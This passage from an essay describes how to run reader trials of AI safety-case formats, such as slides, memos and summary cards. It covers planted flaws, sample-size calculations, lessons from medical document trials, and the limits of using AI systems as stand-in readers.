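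Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which format the writer had read. The compliance experts' emails averaged 2.31 with the report and 3.59 with the card, and their average time fell from about ten minutes to seven and a half. The other two groups also wrote better emails in less time with the card.

This is encouraging for short summaries, but emails earned high marks for varied arguments about risks, benefits, data and safeguards, and the card sets these out under headings, so someone could have scored well by copying its structure. Neither system had a hidden fault, so the experiment couldn't show whether the card's readers made better judgements. One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture", a reasonable worry about any one-page summary.

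Other work on AI documents hasn't yet included a trial. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that decision-makers justify in writing why they understand a case well enough to decide. They would have to list what they don't understand and show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers devised tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on anyone. Reuel and colleagues have conducted interviews about Evaluation Cards but haven't yet run their planned systematic usability tests.

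### Planting a flaw

A trial would start with one safety case, preferably for an invented system so that no real decision depends on it. The designers list every fact in the case and present it in two formats, such as a slide deck and a memo. Someone else checks both against the list, because the effect of a missing fact could be mistaken for an effect of the format. The designers then write a sound version and a flawed version in each format, and each reader receives one of the four documents at random.

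The flaw should be in the argument and serious enough to change the decision. A spelling mistake is unsuitable because, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns, people reviewing safety arguments may look mainly at the presentation anyway. The earlier argument about shutting down a system within seven days would work well. In the sound version, testers simulate new types of attack and the monitoring detects them within a day. In the flawed version, the testers simulate only familiar attacks, but the developer still claims that the monitoring detects new ones.

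Barrett and colleagues note that some new types of cyberattack, launched without AI, went undetected for many weeks, which is a reason to worry about that claim. Designers who need more flaws could start with *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts doubts about published safety arguments into seven broad categories.

Medical editors have run a test like this on their own reviewers. In a trial of reviewer training at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*) sent 607 reviewers papers containing nine deliberate major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, before any training. Directors may also miss a planted flaw, even a serious one.

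### What to ask the readers

Readers should vote on the release first, because later questions might point them to the flaw. They should then answer an open question, such as "What is the weakest point in this case?" People who don't know which version a reader saw should mark the answers. They should count both false alarms and missed flaws, as the comparison of tables and diagrams did with its precision and recall scores.

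Tests of medicine labels are a useful model for questions about facts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires companies to test whether ordinary people understand the labels of non-prescription medicines. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) suggests asking people to apply the label to a situation, such as deciding whether a pregnant woman can take the drug. A guess at a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, so the reader also has to explain the answer. A director might get this question: "Criminals use the system for a new type of attack on a Saturday night. When would you expect the developer to shut it down, and why?"

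The FDA also tells companies to set a target in advance and to claim success only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it. Suppose the target is for 80% of readers to understand the main limit of a test. If 85 of 100 readers understand it, the interval is about 77% to 91%, and the document fails. If 90 do, the interval is about 83% to 94%, and the document passes. A target prevents a developer from choosing the better of two bad formats. If 50% of readers understand the memo and 35% understand the slides, the memo is better, but half the board would still not understand what it is voting on.

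The designers should also record how long people take to read each format, since directors have little time. A format that is faster to read is an improvement only if its readers find at least as many flaws as readers of the slower one.

### Why not just count approvals?

A release team may be tempted to choose the format that wins the most votes. These invented results show why that would be a mistake:

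| Format | Approve the sound case | Approve the flawed case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Memo | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
| Diagram | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

The memo's readers are the best at telling the sound case from the flawed one. The slides get the most approvals, but most of their readers also approve the flawed case. The diagram gets the fewest approvals of the flawed case, which might appeal to a cautious regulator, but its readers usually reject the sound case too, perhaps because they can't follow the diagram.

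People can also reject a flawed case for the wrong reason. The error that the *BMJ* reviewers noticed most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Just under 40% of the reviewers who rejected a paper hadn't reported this error, and some who had reported it didn't reject the paper. A trial therefore needs to record readers' reasons as well as their votes.

### How many readers does it take?

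Suppose 60% of readers find the flaw in the slides, and the designers want to be able to detect a rise to 75% with the memo. A standard formula, given in *Statistical primer*, shows how many readers each version needs:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the formats are equally good. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Both are conventional choices, as Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, explains. The result is:

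n = (1.298 + 0.551)² / 0.0225 ≈ 152

So the trial needs about 304 readers, 152 for the flawed slides and 152 for the flawed memo. Measuring the gap in approval takes more readers because it involves the sound versions too. With approval rates like those above, detecting a 15-point difference between the slides' gap and the memo's would need about 280 readers in each of four groups, one for each version of each format.

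Many studies of officials have been much smaller. In the zoning experiment, about 4% of the local officials invited took part, which left about 83 readers for each brief. At that response rate, finding 304 readers would take about 7,300 invitations, and the companies that train the most advanced models probably don't have that many directors. A test with 30 readers per version would have about a 23% chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 75%.

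### What small medical trials can show

A small trial can still detect a very large difference. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90%, for example, takes about 32 readers per version. Some changes to medical documents have had effects at least that large.

People who write treatment guidelines often work from long reviews of the evidence. A summary-of-findings table gives a review's main results, including patients' risks with and without the treatment and the quality of the evidence. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* (Sharp, Awang Baki and colleagues, 2022) reviewed five trials of summaries for such readers. In one trial, 33 staff of Cochrane, an organisation that produces such reviews, read a review with or without the table. Of those with the table, 93% correctly gave the risk in the comparison group, compared with 44% of those without it. For the risk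 in the treated group, the shares were 87% and 11%. Readers with the table took an average of 1.5 minutes to find the comparison group's risk, compared with 4 minutes for those without it.

The readers worked with medical reviews, yet most of them couldn't give a basic result without the table. The table made no clear difference on two other questions, including how confident the review's authors were, but the trial had so few readers that it could easily have missed a useful improvement on either question.

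Another trial compared an infographic with a plain-language summary. Patient representatives gave the infographic a median of 33 out of 50 for reading experience and the summary 22.5, but the median knowledge score was 7 out of 10 with both formats. In a guide to risk communication published by the FDA, Julie Downs of Carnegie Mellon University recommends testing people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it, because they are poor judges of how much they know.

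### Managing with fewer readers

A trial can use fewer people if each person tests more than one format. *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results* describes a guideline workshop in Kenya where every participant saw three formats, each on a different topic. In the AI trial, each person could read one flawed case as slides and another as a memo. If finding one flaw made a person no more likely to find the other, the trial would need about 155 people instead of 304. It would need even fewer if careful readers tended to find both. For example, if 55% found both flaws, 20% found only the one in the memo and 5% found only the one in the slides, about 85 people would be enough.

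The two cases need different flaws. One flaw may be easier to find than the other, so the designers should randomise which case appears in which format. They should also include some sound cases, because people who have just found a flaw will look harder for the next one.

Testers can also recruit stand-ins, such as auditors, lawyers or directors from other industries. In the experiment by Bogucka and colleagues, the card scored between 1.0 and 1.4 points higher than the report in all three groups, though members of the public wrote weaker emails with both. This suggests that stand-ins can show which format is clearer, even if a real board would score higher or lower. They are a worse guide to persuasion, since the childcare story that persuaded the public did not persuade legislators. It is probably better to recruit people who already have relevant experience than to train others, since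 a Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may only slightly improve how well peer reviewers detect errors.

A developer that can reach only a few real directors can still test a format by watching them read a draft. *Policymaker experiences with rapid response briefs to address health-system and technology questions* describes this kind of user testing with top and mid-level policymakers in Uganda, who talked about a brief in individual interviews as they worked through it. A director could do the same with a draft board paper, then say what its main result means and what would change their vote.

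If 30% of directors would misread a sentence, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five interviewed directors will misread it. If only 10% would, the chance is 41%. Five interviews can't show which of two formats is better, but they can reveal a common misunderstanding in time to fix it.

Downs argues that any evaluation is better than none as long as people understand its limits. A developer with very little money could test one group's knowledge before and after they read the document. She also warns against changing material after testing it. Teachers who adapt a tested lesson for their own pupils are more likely to weaken it than improve it, and a release team that shortens a tested memo just before a meeting could easily weaken it too.

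### Could AI systems play the readers?

AI systems are attractive substitutes for busy directors in these tests because they could read thousands of versions of a format in an afternoon. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave language models questions people had answered in a survey experiment about how accurate information seemed. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes varied between models and didn't consistently match the human results.

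A simulation might correctly predict that more people will find the flaw in the memo, but a board also needs to know whether 62% or 90% of readers will find it. A thousand runs of one model also wouldn't count as a thousand independent readers.

A model may also read more thoroughly than a decision-maker would. It can go through all 186 pages of a risk report without tiring or skipping to the summary, so a warning in small print on page 67 might work in a simulation but be missed in the boardroom. And if the safety case is about the same model, the developer would be relying on that model to help decide how to present the evidence about it.

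AI systems are better suited to preparing the trial. They can check that the slides and the memo contain the same facts, look for a second flaw that the designers introduced by accident, and check the questions for ambiguous wording. The few available directors would then be needed only for the trial itself, where nobody can replace them.
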